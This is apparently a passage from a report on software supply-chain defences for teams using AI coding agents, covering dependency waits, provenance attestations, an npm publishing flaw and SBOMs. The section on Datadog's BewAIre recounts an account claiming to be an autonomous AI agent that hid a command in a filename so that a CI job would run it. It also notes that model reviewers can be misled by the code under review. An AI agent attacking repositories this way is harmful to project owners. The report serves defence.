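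In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, which will probably increase adoption more than the optional setting did. But the wait covers only updates that Dependabot proposes. If the booking team's agent runs "npm install", the team has to set the wait in npm, which has supported one since February 2026. YUL pushes agents towards the newest release, so it would conflict with the wait unless the team made both accept the same version.

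The date a tool checks can also be misleading. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a release, so a release published yesterday from a commit made 100 days ago immediately passes a seven-day wait.

### What does a provenance attestation prove?

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository, commit and build process produced a package. The build system creates it, and users can check the signature. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that provenance attestations let users verify "where and how your package was built".

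Requiring an attestation that a package was built from its public repository helps when the package differs from the public source. The malicious code in codexui-android never appeared on GitHub. If users had accepted only packages with such an attestation, the publisher would have had to put the code, or an instruction to fetch it, where other people could see it. The same requirement would have made the xz attacker's altered release archive harder to hide.

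An attestation doesn't show that the source is safe. Attackers published malware with valid attestations in at least four campaigns between May and September 2026.

| Campaign | How the attackers published | What the attestation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 11 May | They ran their code inside the project's own release process | The project's real release process |
| Red Hat, 1 June | They used a maintainer's account to add a false release process on temporary branches | A temporary branch |
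| keyv, 4 August | They took over a GitHub account and changed the main branch | The real repository and release process |
| GHAPPIER, 9 September | They changed the main branch and the release process | The attacker's commit |

All four attestations were accurate. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the TanStack attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, and that by the end of the day the worm had produced 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages. A check that tested only whether each TanStack package had a valid attestation would have accepted all 84.

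A stricter check could accept only packages built from a project's protected main branch. That would have caught the Red Hat packages, which got through because npm trusted a workflow's filename on any branch (Proulx, 2026, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*). It wouldn't have caught keyv or GHAPPIER, whose attackers had changed the main branch.

GHAPPIER also got past several other checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that someone added it to dforge-mcp, an MCP server. The malware started when a user launched the server, so blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. No public advisory had appeared when the security company CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, so a search for known malicious packages would have found nothing. A waiting period would have worked, because the malicious release was the newest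 version for less than 36 minutes. CloudSEK concluded that provenance attests "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

### The Trusted Publishing flaw

The attackers in these campaigns abused npm's Trusted Publishing feature, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens, such as the one stolen from Cline, with credentials that expire within minutes. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. In October 2026, Bloom Security reported that someone could take over that permission without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains the method.

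1. A maintainer connects a package to a repository, and npm stores the repository's name.
2. The maintainer later renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which can make the old name available.
3. An attacker creates a new repository under the old name and adds a workflow file with the expected filename.
4. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token containing the repository's name and its permanent ID number.
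5. npm checks the name but not the ID, and issues a credential that lets the attacker publish the package.

Bloom tested the whole process on its own package and found more than 1,500 other packages exposed to the same flaw, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. It isn't known whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

A hijacked release would also carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that the attestation names the project's expected repository. This works if the project has moved and the user knows its new address, but less well if the maintainer deleted the repository, because old documentation may still give the name that the attacker has claimed. The attestation proves which repository built the package, but a person still has to check whether that repository belongs to the project.

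GitHub knew about this kind of weakness before Bloom's report. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that the tokens its workflows use to log in to cloud services would include permanent IDs, because a new owner of a recycled name could otherwise gain access. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new npm configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether the change also protects configurations already in use.

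Bloom has not named the exposed packages, so the booking team can't check its lockfile against a list. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of them. This shows that agents do choose such packages, but not that this one was malicious.

### When the diff is ready

In June 2026, GitHub extended the automatic checks for its own coding agent to third-party agents such as Claude and Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* lists three checks, which are on by default:

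- CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, examines what the agent has written.
- GitHub compares new dependencies with its database of published advisories.
- A secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys in the change.

If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request, so some of the work is done before human review. A reviewer should still look at how the agent responded to each finding, since a change that silences a warning doesn't always remove the flaw.

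GitHub says that since October 2025 the checks have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities". This is GitHub's own figure, and it doesn't show how accurate the checks are, because GitHub doesn't say how many pull requests they covered, how many of their warnings were false or how many flaws they missed.

The advisory database can identify a package version with a published flaw, but it can't identify a malicious release that nobody has reported or match the copied calendar files to an advisory. CodeQL can search those files for risky patterns, but it won't recognise every flaw that the upstream project has fixed. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention a licence check, so the team would need a separate tool, such as GitHub's licence check for new packages or a gate like GAIA's for copied code.

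#### Datadog's BewAIre

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, uses language models to look for malicious changes in the nearly 10,000 pull requests it receives each week. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the system, BewAIre. BewAIre collects each diff, adds context and passes it through two stages of model review, which produce a verdict of benign or malicious, with reasons. Datadog's security staff investigate the malicious verdicts.

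On 27 February 2026, an account claiming to be an autonomous AI agent opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. The account had hidden a command in a filename, and one of the project's automated jobs had a flaw that made it run the command.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The attacker opens the pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The automated job runs the hidden command, which fails |
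| 5:26:58 | BewAIre sends an alert |
| 5:44:30 | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The job runs the new command |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker adds a harmless commit on a new branch |

BewAIre correctly raised an alert within 33 seconds, but the command had run 16 seconds before the alert. The second attempt succeeded even though BewAIre flagged it too. Datadog's fixed limits kept the damage small. The job could not change the main branch or approve a pull request, and it held no critical secrets.

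This is one well-documented successful detection, reported by the company that built the system. The article gives no rates for false alarms or missed attacks. At this volume, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms a week. The material under review can also mislead model reviewers, so their approval shouldn't replace limits on what the code can do.

### After the team accepts the change

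Some flaws become public only after a team has imported the affected code. The team can check for them using a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components with their versions and often their licences. When a new advisory appears, a tool can compare it with the SBOM of every application and alert the people responsible.

An SBOM doesn't prevent an attack, and its value depends on how complete it is. A tool that builds one from the lockfile will include transitive packages but miss copied files, ported code and code that a model wrote from memory. The booking team could add the calendar files by hand, with the upstream address and commit. Someone would then have to check whether a new flaw affects the edited copy.

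Alerts also depend on someone publishing an advisory. No advisory existed when CloudSEK recommended that anyone with the malicious dforge-mcp version in their lockfile treat it as a warning sign. A team with an accurate inventory could have searched for that version as soon as it read CloudSEK's report.

Removing the package after an alert may not be enough. The malware in the TanStack attack added hooks to Claude Code and Visual Studio Code so it would run again. It could also have sent out credentials before anyone noticed. A person has to work out which machines ran the package, check the agents' settings and replace any exposed keys.

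In its September 2025 alert, after the first Shai-Hulud attack, CISA advised organisations to search their lockfiles for affected packages, including transitive ones, and to pin dependencies to versions released before the attack. It also advised them to replace developers' credentials, watch for unusual network traffic and require login methods that resist phishing. Criminals were stealing npm maintainers' passwords through fake login pages at the time, as DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2025) describes. CISA's steps apply whether a person or an agent installed the package, but a team that uses agents also has to search the agents' session logs and the temporary machines they ran on.

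The table below matches the main risks of an import to these checks.

| Risk | Checks that address it | Judgement left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | Approved list, malware scan, waiting period, provenance attestation | Does the project need this package, and do its publishers deserve trust? |
| Harm before the diff | Isolated machine without credentials, limited network access, disabled install scripts | Which scripts, services and credentials does the task really require? |
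| Vulnerable version | Advisory check before acceptance, SBOM and alerts afterwards | Does the flaw affect this application, and is the fix urgent enough to skip the wait? |
| Copied flaw | Code scan, comparison with the upstream commit, SBOM entry for copied files | Can an attacker reach the flaw, and who will follow upstream's fixes? |
| Licence conflict | Licence scan for packages, licence gate for copied files | Can the team accept the terms, and does a port still derive from the original? |
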